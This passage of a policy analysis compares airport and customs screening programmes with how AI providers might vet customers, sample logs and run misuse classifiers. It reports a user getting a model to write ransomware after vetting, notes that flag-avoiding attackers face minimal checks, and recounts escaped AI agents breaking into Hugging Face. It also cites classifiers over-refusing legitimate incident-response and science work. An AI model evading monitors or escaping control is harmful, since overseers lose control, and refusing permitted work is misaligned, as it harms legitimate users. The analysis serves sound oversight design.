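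Several layers of security may fail together, because an attacker with no criminal record is likely to pass the background check and also to be missing from every watchlist. Attackers may also join PreCheck because its screening is lighter. The conclusion that PreCheck did little harm seems better supported than the conclusion that it made flying safer.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

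Fixed screening routines are predictable, which is a weakness even when the equipment works. Raphael Ron, an Israeli aviation-security expert quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argues that terrorists can rely on detection machines to do only what they were built to do. Los Angeles airport tried to make part of its security less predictable with ARMOR, a computer system from the University of Southern California. From 2007, ARMOR randomised the schedules of police checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals.

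ARMOR treats security as an inspection game in which the police commit to a random strategy and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. Suppose an attack would do 10 units of harm at terminal A and 5 at terminal B, and a single dog team prevents any attack at the terminal where it is working. If the team always guards A, the attacker goes to B and does 5 units of harm. If the team spends half its time at each, the attacker goes to A, where the expected harm is also 5. The best plan is to guard A two-thirds of the time and B the rest, which reduces the expected harm to 3.3 at either terminal.

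The real problem has more targets, more patrols and several possible kinds of attacker with different aims. The police estimate the harm at each target and how likely each kind of attacker is. The program searches for the patrol probabilities that give the police the best result after each attacker has chosen his best response. It then uses those probabilities to draw a random schedule, which the police can change if they have to.

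In simulations, ARMOR did better than patrols that gave every target the same chance of a visit. Police also found weapons at some of the checkpoints it scheduled. But unlike the Rajasthan experiment, which had comparison police stations, the ARMOR deployment had no comparison airport, so these finds don't show that ARMOR deterred or caught more people than another schedule would have.

The same research group later designed threat-screening games, which are models for deciding how thoroughly to search each passenger. The attacker chooses a flight, a time and a weapon, but can't choose the risk level the authorities assign him. The model allocates scanners and staff within their capacity.

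Suppose two flights have 300 passengers each, and the airport can put only 300 people in total through a body scanner, which detects 80% of attackers. Everyone else goes through a metal detector, which detects 30%. A successful attack would do 10 units of harm on the first flight and 5 on the second. If the airport scans half of each flight, the attacker chooses the first flight and the expected harm is 4.5. If it randomly selects 80% of passengers on the first flight and 20% on the second, the expected harm is 3 on both. The less dangerous flight gets fewer scans, but not so few that the attacker would prefer it.

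Finding the exact solution takes too long when there are many flights and types of equipment. The researchers' algorithm first calculates what share of each group of passengers should get each kind of search, then converts those shares into a plan for whole numbers of passengers that the equipment can handle. The evidence that this works comes from simulations. The assumption about risk levels is also a serious limitation for AI providers, because an attacker who steals a vetted account has chosen his own risk level.

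### Learning from tests and smugglers

Attacks on aircraft are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence of how well a change in screening works. The Congressional Research Service notes that Israel avoided major attacks on its airlines and airports for more than 40 years, but nobody has determined how much its screening methods contributed.

Covert tests, in which investigators try to get weapons past the checkpoint, provide more direct evidence. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2015, a speaker cited leaked results in which TSA's screening had failed 96% of the time. The figure covered checkpoints in general, so it doesn't show whether PreCheck lanes were worse. If ordinary screening was that poor, though, lighter screening could have missed only slightly more weapons, and improving the checkpoint was more urgent than deciding whom to excuse from it.

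Comparing detection rates in two lanes takes a fair number of covert tests. In RAND's example, halving the screening effort cuts detection from 60% to 37%. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall that large, TSA would need about 70 tests per lane. For a fall from 60% to 50%, it would need about 385 per lane.

An AI provider can run this many tests far more cheaply than an airport. It can stage misuse from both vetted and ordinary accounts and count how often its classifiers and reviewers recognise it. It also sees much more real misuse than TSA sees terrorism, and if it keeps logs, it can search them for misuse it missed. But misuse is sometimes harder to recognise than a suitcase full of cocaine.

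## What happened when customs excused vetted traders and travellers?

Under its schemes for trusted members, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects vetted companies' cargo less often and usually lets vetted travellers skip the first inspection by an officer at the airport. The European Union has a similar scheme for companies. Customs officers find smuggled goods every day, so these schemes offer more evidence than airport security about how vetted members behave. But customs services have often kept poor records of how much they checked members and what they found.

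### What a trusted trader has to show

The main American scheme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), began in November 2001. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), it has almost 11,000 members, including importers, airlines, shipping lines, lorry firms and customs brokers. They account for more than half of US imports by value. A member must look for weak points in its supply chain, screen its employees and business partners, control the seals on its containers and test its computer security. If something goes wrong, it must start its own investigation immediately.

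Members enter the lowest of three tiers once CBP has reviewed their documents. They reach the second once CBP's specialists confirm that they do what the documents describe, and the third if their security exceeds the minimum. Members in higher tiers can get lower risk scores in the computer system that helps CBP choose cargo to inspect. No member is fully exempt, since officers can still examine any shipment.

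Some importers in the upper tiers also avoid most of the delay when CBP selects one container from a larger shipment. They can take the others to their own premises, where the containers stay sealed until CBP has finished with the first, so CBP can still inspect them. Log review similarly lets an AI provider examine customers' work later without interrupting it.

In its early years, CTPAT gave members benefits long before anyone had visited them. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) reported that importers were getting reduced scrutiny with "limited assurance of improved security". GAO found that by November 2004, CBP had validated only 409 of the 4,153 members whose paperwork it had accepted. An AI provider takes the same risk if it relies on applicants' descriptions of their own work.

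The EU calls its trusted traders authorised economic operators, and the scheme follows World Customs Organization standards. The European Commission requires them to have a good customs and tax record, proper accounts, sound finances and no criminal offences related to their business. Depending on the type of status, they must also show professional competence or adequate security. In return they get fewer inspections of goods and documents, priority when customs does inspect, and easier access to simplified procedures. Agencia Tributaria's *Fewer physical and documentary controls* (2016), a page of EU guidelines from the Spanish tax agency, adds that customs can still check a trusted trader because of a specific threat or under other laws, such as those on product safety.

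The European Court of Auditors' *Authorised Economic Operators* (2023) reports that membership grew from 512 firms in 2008 to 18,210 in 2022, and that members were involved in 74% of imports in 2020. If customs halved its usual checks on 74% of consignments, the same staff could check the remaining 26% about 2.4 times as often.

### How much less does customs inspect them?

CBP used to advertise that middle-tier members' shipments were about 3.5 times less likely to face a security examination than non-members' shipments, and that top-tier members' shipments were nine times less likely. Under the square-root rule for dividing checks, a ninefold difference would make sense only if top-tier shipments were 81 times less risky than non-members'.

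CBP may never have delivered the reduction in examinations. In 2017, GAO compared examination rates for air, lorry, sea and rail cargo over five years and found that members did not consistently face fewer examinations than non-members. Middle-tier members did not consistently face fewer examinations than those in the lowest tier either. The programme's managers were surprised, investigated, and concluded that their data or formulas contained errors. They had not been reviewing the figures regularly, so nobody knew how much less CBP was inspecting its members. CBP has since acted on GAO's recommendations.

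An agency that doesn't know how often it checks each tier can't tell whether a tier is safe. It also can't correct for unequal checking when it compares violations across tiers.

European traders have also had mixed experiences. Only 60% of trusted traders surveyed by the European Court of Auditors had noticed fewer controls, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied*. The court concluded that the trusted-trader scheme makes legitimate trade easier and supply chains safer, but that the EU had no adequate way of measuring the scheme's performance. It also found that countries interpreted the requirement for a clean customs record differently. Because every EU country recognises a status granted by any other, a lenient decision in one country applies in all of them.

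Customs checks on ordinary traders vary even more. The Brussels Times' *EU auditors* covers a 2021 audit that found the share of import declarations checked ranged from under 1% in one country to over 60% in another. The auditors didn't name the countries, because traders could then have targeted the ones that checked least. AI providers have a similar problem when customers can reach the same model through several cloud platforms with different monitoring.

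### Do vetted traders break the rules less?

CTPAT members look very safe at first. They account for over half of imports by value, but GAO found that they were involved in about 1% of the security incidents that CBP recorded in the cargo supply chain between fiscal years 2020 and 2024 (roughly 2,200 of 215,000). Those incidents involved 480 companies, about 4% of the membership.

Most of this difference may have nothing to do with vetting. Express delivery companies, which carry large numbers of small parcels, accounted for 81% of the incidents. If none of the members' incidents involved express deliveries, members were involved in about 5% of the rest. CBP also tries to inspect members less often than other companies. If it inspected them a quarter as often, it would find only about a quarter as many violations among them, even if they were equally dishonest.

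The records also leave out incidents that CBP's field offices discovered or that members reported themselves, but staff sometimes logged one incident several times because several members were involved. Recorded incidents involving members rose about fourfold between 2023 and 2024, which officials attributed to the programme starting to count small trademark violations and chemicals used to make fentanyl. An AI provider could see a similar jump after improving its classifiers, even if its customers hadn't changed.

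Airlines and shipping lines together made up less than 1% of members but appeared in about 60% of members' incident entries. They carry other companies' goods, so they have far more chances than a single importer to be involved in smuggling, often without knowing what is in a container. A software company that passes its customers' requests to an AI model is in a similar position.

### What happened after CBP found a violation

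Under CBP's guidance, staff were supposed to investigate every security incident that involved a member, work out who was at fault and decide whether to suspend or remove the company. In five years they completed 35 such investigations, covering less than 2% of the incidents. Officials told GAO that the guidance was out of date and that staff decided case by case whether a full investigation was necessary. According to the available records, CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members involved, or 35%.

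The scheme failed badly with one airline. In September 2021, officers seized prescription medicines in a case involving the airline. Staff recorded that they wouldn't investigate but didn't explain why. The airline was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023. CBP reinstated it the following April, and it was involved in another incident the same day. By the end of September 2024, it had been involved in 76 incidents since its return, and GAO found no further action by CBP.

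Weak enforcement makes inspections much less of a deterrent. In the earlier example, checking 9.5% of the time was enough to deter an ordinary vetted firm. If the provider punished only 35% of the firms it caught, and just stopped the misuse in the other cases, it would have to check 25% of the time.

Suspending every company named in an incident would be unfair, since the airline may not have known about the medicines. GAO asked CBP to write down its criteria and have staff record the reasons for their decisions. An AI provider would need to do the same, especially for large customers, whose accounts are expensive to close.

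### Global Entry and the checks that lapsed

Global Entry is CBP's programme for air travellers. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audited it in *CBP's Global Entry Program Is Vulnerable to Exploitation* (2019), when it had more than 5.4 million members. CBP checks applicants against 21 data systems, takes their fingerprints and interviews them. It rechecks members against law-enforcement records every 24 hours. At the time of the audit, arriving members used a kiosk, which printed a receipt to show an officer on the way out. The kiosk could also randomly send a member to an officer.

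The auditors drew a random sample of members whose applications had produced a possible match in CBP's databases, and found four whom CBP should have rejected. One had applied with a passport that had been reported lost or stolen, one had several arrests and misdemeanours, and one had a drugs violation for which the officer hadn't obtained the court papers. In the fourth case, the interviewing officer didn't know what information a colleague had wanted from the applicant.

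The exact sample size is redacted in the published version, but it was at least 272, so the four ineligible members made up at most about 1.5% of the sample. The same rate across all 663,936 members in that group would mean up to 9,800 ineligible people, though an estimate from four cases is very rough. The rate for the whole programme was probably lower, because the auditors sampled only people with a possible match. In a reply quoted by Medill's *Watchdog agency finds security gaps in Global Entry screening program* (2019), CBP said that none of the four had links to national security concerns and that half qualified for reinstatement.

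The auditors found worse problems at the exits. They watched 231 members leave at nine airports, and no officer checked the security digit on a receipt. At seven of the airports, supervisors hadn't given officers the daily code that a genuine receipt should carry. Officers found the checks cumbersome and feared they would slow passengers down. In covert tests between 2010 and 2017, CBP's own testers got into the country with fake receipts in 2 of 11 attempts. So a person could avoid the vetting by forging a receipt, much as a thief does by using a stolen AI session.

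CBP also required staff to check its vetting by rereading 20 randomly chosen applications each month. In 12 of the 24 months in 2016 and 2017 they reread none, and in another four they reread fewer than 20. They still reread 623 applications over the two years, more than the 480 required, because they did so many in early 2016 and late 2017. Between July 2016 and February 2017 they reread only ten. An AI provider that published only an annual number of random checks could hide an eight-month gap in the same way.

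When CBP inspected its own performance, it mostly checked customer service, such as whether applicants could get timely interviews, and scored about 93%. CBP accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that the programme was vulnerable to exploitation.

### Commuters who carried drugs without knowing it

CBP applies the same vetting standard to SENTRI, a programme whose members can use faster lanes when they drive in from Mexico. An applicant can have at most one minor conviction, which must be more than ten years old and can't involve drugs, weapons or smuggling. But smugglers have hidden drugs in members' cars without the drivers' knowledge and collected them after the crossing. Commuters are useful for this because they cross regularly and tend to park in the same places.

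Vetting can't stop smugglers from hiding drugs in a trusted driver's car, just as it can't stop an air passenger from unknowingly carrying a weapon. A random search can find the drugs, but it is unlikely to deter the smuggler, who isn't in the car. If he loses a load worth 1 when officers find it and makes a profit of 2 when they don't, the chance of discovery would have to be 67% to deter him. Meanwhile, the driver may go to jail for somebody else's crime. An AI provider that finds misuse in a trusted account should therefore stop the activity at once, but consider that the owner may be a victim before banning them permanently.

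### Measuring what targeted inspections miss

US customs also runs random compliance examinations, in which officers thoroughly check some people, vehicles or shipments they would otherwise have let through. Customs can use the results to estimate what its targeted checks missed, as an AI provider could with a random sample of accounts.

Suppose a million cars cross the border. Officers search 20,000 that look suspicious and find 400 violations, a rate of 2%. They then search 2,000 of the other 980,000 at random and find four, a rate of 0.2%. The officers are good at choosing cars, since the ones they chose were ten times as likely to contain a violation. But a rate of 0.2% means there were about 1,960 violations among the cars they didn't target, so targeting caught only about 17% of the total.

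The sample contained only four violations, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 43%. A larger sample would narrow the range. An AI provider could make the same calculation separately for vetted and unvetted accounts.

### Inspecting some cases in order to learn

Customs services increasingly choose which shipments to inspect using software that learns from the results of past inspections. If the software always picks the shipments it rates most suspicious, it learns only about those. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that, for insurance claims, this strategy can prevent the software from ever learning the true pattern of fraud. Choosing claims purely at random avoids the problem but tends to find little fraud, because most claims are honest.

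The paper's compromise is to check claims at random, with each claim's chance of being checked proportional to the software's estimate of its probability of fraud. In Press's search for a single known offender, proportional checking did no better than uniform checking. Here its purpose is different, to keep testing groups that the software rates as honest.

Inspecting some shipments that seem low-risk can be useful. In a simple example, a customs service makes 100 inspections a month. Its software estimates that 5% of shipments from group A are fraudulent and only 1% from group B, so the service inspects only group A and finds five frauds a month. Smugglers then move to group B, where the real rate rises to 10%. The software doesn't detect the change because it receives no new data about group B.

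If the service had reserved ten inspections a month for group B, it would have found one fewer fraud in group A every two months. Within three months of the change, it would have found an average of three frauds in B, with a 96% chance of finding at least one. Once it moved all its inspections to B, it would have found ten frauds a month instead of five.

Kim and co-authors tested this idea on customs data in *Take a Chance*. They simulated years of inspections using import declarations from an African customs service, and had the software learn from each round. Inspecting a mix of likely frauds and cases the software was uncertain about eventually worked better than inspecting only likely frauds, because the pattern of trade changed over time. The software still decides which cases are uncertain, so unlike a random check, this method may overlook a kind of fraud that the software confidently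 classifies as harmless. An AI provider that uses uncertain cases to train its classifiers should therefore still review some cases chosen purely at random.

### When inspectors steer the draw

Random selection does little good if a dishonest trader can choose his inspector. Customs collects 48% of Madagascar's tax revenue, according to VoxDev's *Corruption in Customs* (2022). Official rules at the country's main port require import declarations to be assigned to inspectors at random. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) looked for departures from this rule, particularly cases where inspectors handled certain customs brokers' declarations more often than chance would explain.

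For example, suppose a broker files 100 declarations at a port with ten inspectors. Random assignment would give each inspector about ten. The probability that a particular inspector gets 25 or more by chance is less than 1 in 70,000. Even among 1,000 such pairs of brokers and inspectors, there would be only about a 1% chance that any pair reached that number by chance. The test requires only the assignment records, so it can reveal a corrupt arrangement without a confession.

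The declarations that were suspiciously assigned to inspectors carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet inspectors were less likely to label them fraudulent and cleared them faster. *Corruption in Customs* estimates that the scheme cost about 3% of all taxes collected, and that a few inspectors accounted for most of the loss.

Madagascar then had an outside party assign the declarations. This confirmed that the researchers' method worked, but participants found a new way to manipulate the assignments and the corruption returned. In a randomised trial in the same customs service, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that giving inspectors better information helped to reduce fraud, but that corruption seemed to weaken the effect.

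An AI provider's reviewers probably face fewer bribes than customs inspectors, but some staff still have reasons to interfere. A sales manager may not want anyone to examine the company's largest customer, and a reviewer may prefer short, easy logs. The software that randomly selects accounts should therefore assign the reviewers too, and keep a record that neither sales staff nor reviewers can change. The provider should also compare the completed reviews with the original selection, because staff could still skip or replace a case. A second person rechecking a random sample of the reviews would help catch a reviewer who clears everything.

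### Containers, bombs and catastrophic misuse

Most of the violations in these audits involved things like drugs and counterfeit goods. A customs service can tolerate missing some of these, but not a nuclear bomb. In *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) used a game-theory model with publicly available data to examine whether the United States could deter terrorists from smuggling in a bomb without inspecting every container.

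One modelling study found that inspecting only some containers can be enough to deter an attack if the country can credibly threaten severe retaliation. Without that threat, the country would probably have to inspect every container. Partial inspection could still deter an attack in theory, but perhaps not in practice. The result held when particular assumptions in the model were changed, and the study concluded that a country's retaliation policy may matter more than the exact share of containers it inspects.

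The deterrence condition from the basic inspection game gives a similar answer. Suppose inspectors recognise 80% of the bombs they come across. The table shows how large an attacker's loss from being caught would have to be, compared with his gain from success, to deter him.

| Containers inspected | Chance of catching the bomb | Loss needed to deter the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0.25 times the gain |
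| 50% | 40% | 1.5 times the gain |
| 5% | 4% | 24 times the gain |

Threats of retaliation don't deter attackers who expect the defender to back down. *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons* (Shan and Zhuang, 2014) extended the model to let the defender decide after an attack whether to carry out its threat. The defender may not retaliate if backing down would do little damage to its reputation. CBP's treatment of the airline is a much milder example of the same problem.

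An AI provider can close accounts and inform the police, but unlike a government, it can't threaten a state or a terrorist group with anything comparable to military retaliation. Random log review therefore can't be its main defence against someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

An AI provider can run classifiers over every request, whereas opening or scanning every container would be expensive and slow for customs. But classifiers still miss some dangerous requests.

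The timing of the check also matters. The proposals to inspect every container included inspections at foreign ports, where officers could find a bomb before it reached an American city. Similarly, a classifier can block a dangerous answer before the user receives it, which a log review can't do.

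## What does each approach cost, and who pays?

The provider bears only part of the burden of monitoring. Users lose time when a filter blocks honest work, and misuse that gets through harms the public. An exemption often shifts the burden between these groups, so it can benefit a vetted customer while leaving everyone else worse off.

### What providers pay

Automated screening has become much cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the company's filters for weapons-related questions added 23.7% to computing costs, while the current version adds about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues found that screening in two stages, together with newer models and other efficiencies, cut the cost by nearly three quarters, and that adding a probe cut the remainder by about seven-eighths. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes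 about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% to the more expensive second stage.

Storing text also costs little. A firm that exchanged a billion tokens a day with a model would produce roughly 4 gigabytes of text daily, or 120 gigabytes in 30 days. Storing all of it would cost $3 a month, assuming a price of 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month.

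Staff cost much more. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. That is about 63,000 bans a day, so software must decide nearly all of them. But 398,000 banned users appealed. If a person spent ten minutes on each appeal, the work would take about 66,000 hours, or 64 full-time staff for half a year. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one in nine of those appealed. The share of all bans that were wrong could be much lower, since people running fake accounts in bulk may rarely appeal. But some honest users probably gave up without appealing.

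Vetting also takes staff time. PreCheck's fee of about $80 is a rough guide to the cost of checking an identity and searching official records. At that price, vetting the 50,000 trusted accounts in the running example would cost $4 million. Reviewing a testing firm's accreditations and client references probably costs more per account, and checking one person's photo ID probably costs less.

### What users pay

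Wrongful blocking affects some users much more than others. A chemist might find Fable 5 useless because of a filter that a typical customer would hardly notice. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's figure that Fable 5 rerouted requests to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions, but this average doesn't show how the effect varies by subject. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the company Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure in its tests, Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

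Anthropic's September update has since cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Over-blocking also costs the provider money. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

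A stricter filter can still inconvenience users less than a delayed release. Anthropic says that making Fable 5's biology filter more precise before release would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many customers who never ask about biology.

Vetted users avoid some blocks but have to wait for approval. Anthropic aims to decide applications for Defense Access, the broadest tier of its Cyber Verification Program, within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, though high demand has made reviews take longer, and it sets no target for Specialized Access. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting for a higher one, which is an easy way to make delays less disruptive. Applicants also spend time collecting evidence and tightening their account security.

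*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) gives an example from April 2026, when the programme had a single level of access. Anthropic's coding assistant blocked Helton's question about settings in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. He applied to the programme and was approved a few days later. He then got the model to write ransomware, which his approval specifically excluded. The filter delayed an honest user by several days, and the vetting gave the public little protection.

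Users who won't let the provider keep their logs can pay to store them in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who choose this option pay the cloud company for storing, reading, writing and transferring the monitoring data. Staff to read the alerts will probably cost more. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts to companies' security teams rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% were noise. If flags from the new system are no better, a company will have to read about 17 for each genuine one, which a bank can manage more easily than a small law firm.

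### Security teams blocked during an attack

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To work out what the agent had done, the security team needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands. The team first tried commercial AI models, but their filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

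*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The attacker was a combination of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. The refusals were probably mistakes by Anthropic's own standards, since Anthropic lists analyzing logs, responding to incidents and studying malware as harmless work that its filters aren't meant to block.

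Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. It finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* says the switch delayed the response, though neither company says by how long. Hugging Face also benefited because the stolen credentials in its logs never left its own systems. The company stressed that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

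Most organisations would find the switch harder. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, points out that buying suitable computers can take months and that few security teams have people who can run a large model. Wrong blocks therefore harm small organisations most. They can also affect people who aren't under attack. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that both Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools refused to complete a security review of a team's own open-source project.

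These cases support exempting vetted defenders from some blocking. But a team that applies for access during an attack may finish an analysis that takes hours by other means before a two-day review ends. Security teams should therefore apply in advance, as they would arrange a contract with an outside investigator. A provider could also grant emergency access within minutes, but an attacker could claim to be a victim. Limiting such access to a few days and guaranteeing that a person reviews everything done with it would be safer.

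Blocking has a less obvious disadvantage for the public. When Hugging Face moved to a model on its own computers, no AI provider could monitor the work. That did no harm in this case, but a provider that drives away many security professionals can no longer monitor the few among them who misuse models.

### Does an exemption free resources?

RAND's case for trusted travellers depends on moving the screening effort saved on them to other passengers. Most exemptions on AI services save nothing that a provider could move this way. If automated screening adds 1% to computing costs and vetted accounts produce half the traffic, exempting them saves 0.5%. The provider can't turn that computing power into investigators. It also can't use it to screen more of other users' requests, because the classifier already checks them all.

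Relaxed blocking saves much more, but the saving goes to the vetted users. Suppose 5,000 of the vetted accounts in the running example belong to security professionals, and each loses two hours a month to wrong blocks. Removing those blocks would save them 10,000 hours a month. That is an excellent reason to exempt them from some blocking, but the time they save doesn't help the provider find misuse elsewhere.

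Only an exemption from human review frees effort the provider can use on other accounts. How much this helps depends on whether any of those accounts are worth reviewing.

### One budget spent three ways

The running example can test this, with the following assumptions:

- As before, 10 of the 100 misusers are vetted, and the software flags 580 unvetted accounts and 509 vetted ones.
- Reviewers examine 1,000 accounts a month and recognise half of the misusers they examine.
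- Reviewers wrongly conclude that 1% of the honest accounts they examine are misusing the model. These are the false alarms in the table.
- A flagged account takes two hours to review and an unflagged one takes an hour.
- Nobody changes their behaviour because of the plan.

Under the exemption plan, reviewers read every flag on an unvetted account and use their other 420 reviews on randomly chosen unvetted accounts that weren't flagged. They never review vetted accounts.

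Under uniform random checking, they pick 1,000 accounts from the full 100,000 and ignore the flags.

Under the reduced-rate plan, reviewers read all the flags on unvetted accounts and 320 randomly chosen flags on vetted ones. They use the remaining 100 reviews on unflagged accounts drawn at random from both the vetted and unvetted halves, which gives every account at least about a 0.1% chance of being checked each month.

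| Plan | Misusers found per month | False alarms | Hours | Chance of catching a given vetted misuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users exempt | 40.5 | 9.2 | 1,580 | 0% |
| Uniform random | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1,010 | 0.5% |
| Reduced rate with a minimum | 43.3 | 9.1 | 1,900 | 28% |

Uniform random checking is a very poor way to find misusers. It produces 20 false alarms for each misuser it finds, even though reviewers correctly clear about 99% of honest accounts. A provider could justify random checks for deterrence or measurement, but not as a replacement for reviewing flags.

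The exemption plan does slightly worse than the reduced-rate plan because reviewers have no good use for the time it saves. They already read every flag on unvetted accounts, so they spend the saved time on 420 random checks, which find about one misuser every two years. Most flags on vetted accounts are false, but reviewing one is still far more likely to uncover misuse than checking an account chosen at random.

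This changes if reviewers can't keep up with the flags on unvetted users. Suppose the provider can afford only 500 reviews a month. Under the exemption plan, reviewers spend them all on those flags. Under the reduced-rate plan, they review 350 flags on unvetted users and 100 on vetted users, and make 50 random checks. The table shows how many misusers each plan finds as more of the 100 misusers get into the vetted half.

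| Misusers in the vetted half | Exempt, 1,000 reviews | Reduced rate, 1,000 reviews | Exempt, 500 reviews | Reduced rate, 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 38.2 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 34.9 | 25.3 |
| 30 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 28.0 | 22.2 |
| 60 | 18.0 | 35.8 | 16.8 | 16.6 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 31.8 | 4.4 | 10.1 |

With 1,000 reviews, the reduced-rate plan is better unless almost none of the misusers are in the vetted half. With 500, the exemption plan is better until about 61 of the 100 misusers are vetted. Uniform random checking finds 0.5 misusers a month with 1,000 reviews and 0.25 with 500, however many of the misusers are vetted. It finds more than the exemption plan only when about 99 of the 100 are vetted.

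Exempting vetted users from human review helps a provider find more misusers when it has a backlog of other flags that are more likely to reveal misuse. The provider can measure its backlog, but it can only guess how many misusers have passed its vetting. If it clears the backlog by hiring reviewers or improving its software, it should start reading vetted users' flags again.

The reduced-rate plan is less attractive if honest security work triggers the filters more often. With three times as many false flags on vetted accounts, the same 320 reviews would find one vetted misuser a month instead of nearly three. The plan would still find slightly more misusers than the exemption plan with 1,000 reviews, but the chance of catching a given vetted misuser would fall from 28% to below 10%.

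That chance also affects deterrence, which the budget leaves out. In the basic inspection game, a 20% chance of being caught was enough to deter a vetted firm with a stronger model. The reduced-rate plan exceeds 20%, but only for misuse that the software usually flags. An attacker who knows how to avoid flags faces only the minimum check rate, which gives a 0.05% chance of being caught each month.

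### The price of finding one more misuser

Reading the 320 flags on vetted users takes 640 hours and finds 2.8 misusers, or about 226 hours per misuser. Reading the flags on unvetted users takes about 29 hours per misuser. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, the provider pays about $23,000 to find a vetted misuser and $2,900 to find an unvetted one. With three times as many false flags, finding a vetted misuser would cost about $67,000.

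Most of the harm from a missed misuser falls on other people, such as a company whose systems he breaks into, so a provider that considered only its own budget might reasonably stop reading flags on vetted users. The extra reviews are still worth their cost to society if finding a vetted misuser prevents more than $23,000 of harm on average. That seems likely for misuse of a powerful cybersecurity model and unlikely for spam.

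Only the harm the AI adds counts, because some attackers would have succeeded without it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) tries to judge this added harm by comparing the speed, scale and depth of attacks with and without AI. These comparisons don't give a dollar value, so a provider would have to estimate one. It should do so separately for each tier, since a misuser can do more damage with a more capable model.

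Vetting takes a lot of staff time compared with the reviews it might replace. If staff spent half an hour on each of the 50,000 vetted accounts, they would need 25,000 hours. Reading all 509 flags from these accounts every month would take about 12,200 hours a year. A provider that vetted customers only to avoid reading their flags would need about two years to recover the time. The honest work that vetting unblocks is a much stronger reason to do it.

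## Which approach can be justified to the people being checked?

Nearly everyone a provider checks is honest, so it has to justify its checks mainly to people who have done nothing wrong. They may object to random checks because a stranger read their work for no reason, or to exemptions because the provider checks them and leaves somebody else alone.

A random check doesn't imply that the user is under suspicion, because nothing they did affected the selection, and everyone in the same tier faces the same odds. But random checks also mean that reviewers read innocent people's logs. If the provider in the running example reviewed 1,000 of its 100,000 accounts at random each month, an honest user would have an 11% chance of being reviewed at least once in a year.

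An exemption spares people with a good reason to keep their work private, such as doctors and lawyers, but only if they can prove who they are. Everyone else is still subject to checks. In the running example, 49,910 of the 50,000 unvetted accounts are honest, so if the provider checks that half more heavily, almost everyone affected will have done nothing to deserve it.

### What air passengers accept

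Nguyen, Rosoff and John (2017) tried to measure how much travellers would give up for equal treatment at airports. They surveyed 222 people online, recruited in 2013 (Gersema, 2017). Each participant considered an airport that picks some passengers for a second, more thorough search. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three ways of picking passengers: by chance, by behaviour such as signs of stress, or by characteristics such as age, sex and nationality.

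Participants then made ten trade-offs between equal treatment and money, time, convenience or safety. According to Newswise's *Study Reveals What Air Travelers Will Tolerate for Non-Discriminatory Security Screening* (2017), those whose airport picked people by personal characteristics would wait up to 15 extra minutes to avoid unequal treatment, while the other two groups would wait only five. About half of all participants would pay up to $15 a flight for equal treatment, and about half would let up to two more passengers in every hundred board with contraband. Roughly 10% considered equal protection worth great sacrifice.

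The researchers concluded that most people would give up little for equality. But participants in the random group had little inequality to remove, and one of the researchers said people already regard random screening as fair. The comparison between groups is more informative. If AI users share the participants' views, they would resent a tier based on nationality more than either random checks or flags based on what an account does. The exact amounts mean little, though, because the money and time participants gave up were hypothetical.

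Hasisi and Weisburd (2011), in *Going beyond Ascribed Identities*, surveyed 308 Israeli Jewish and 306 Israeli Arab passengers at Ben Gurion Airport in Israel just after their security checks. About 60% of the people they approached refused to take part, mostly because they were in a hurry to get to the duty-free shops.

| Passengers who... | Israeli Jews | Israeli Arabs |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the security inspectors | 85% | 65% |
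| said the check made them feel safer on the flight | 88% | 80% |
| had a suitcase opened, or a companion's | 10% | 46% |
| felt that staff treated them differently from others | 13% | 33% |
| felt humiliated | 5.5% | 19% |

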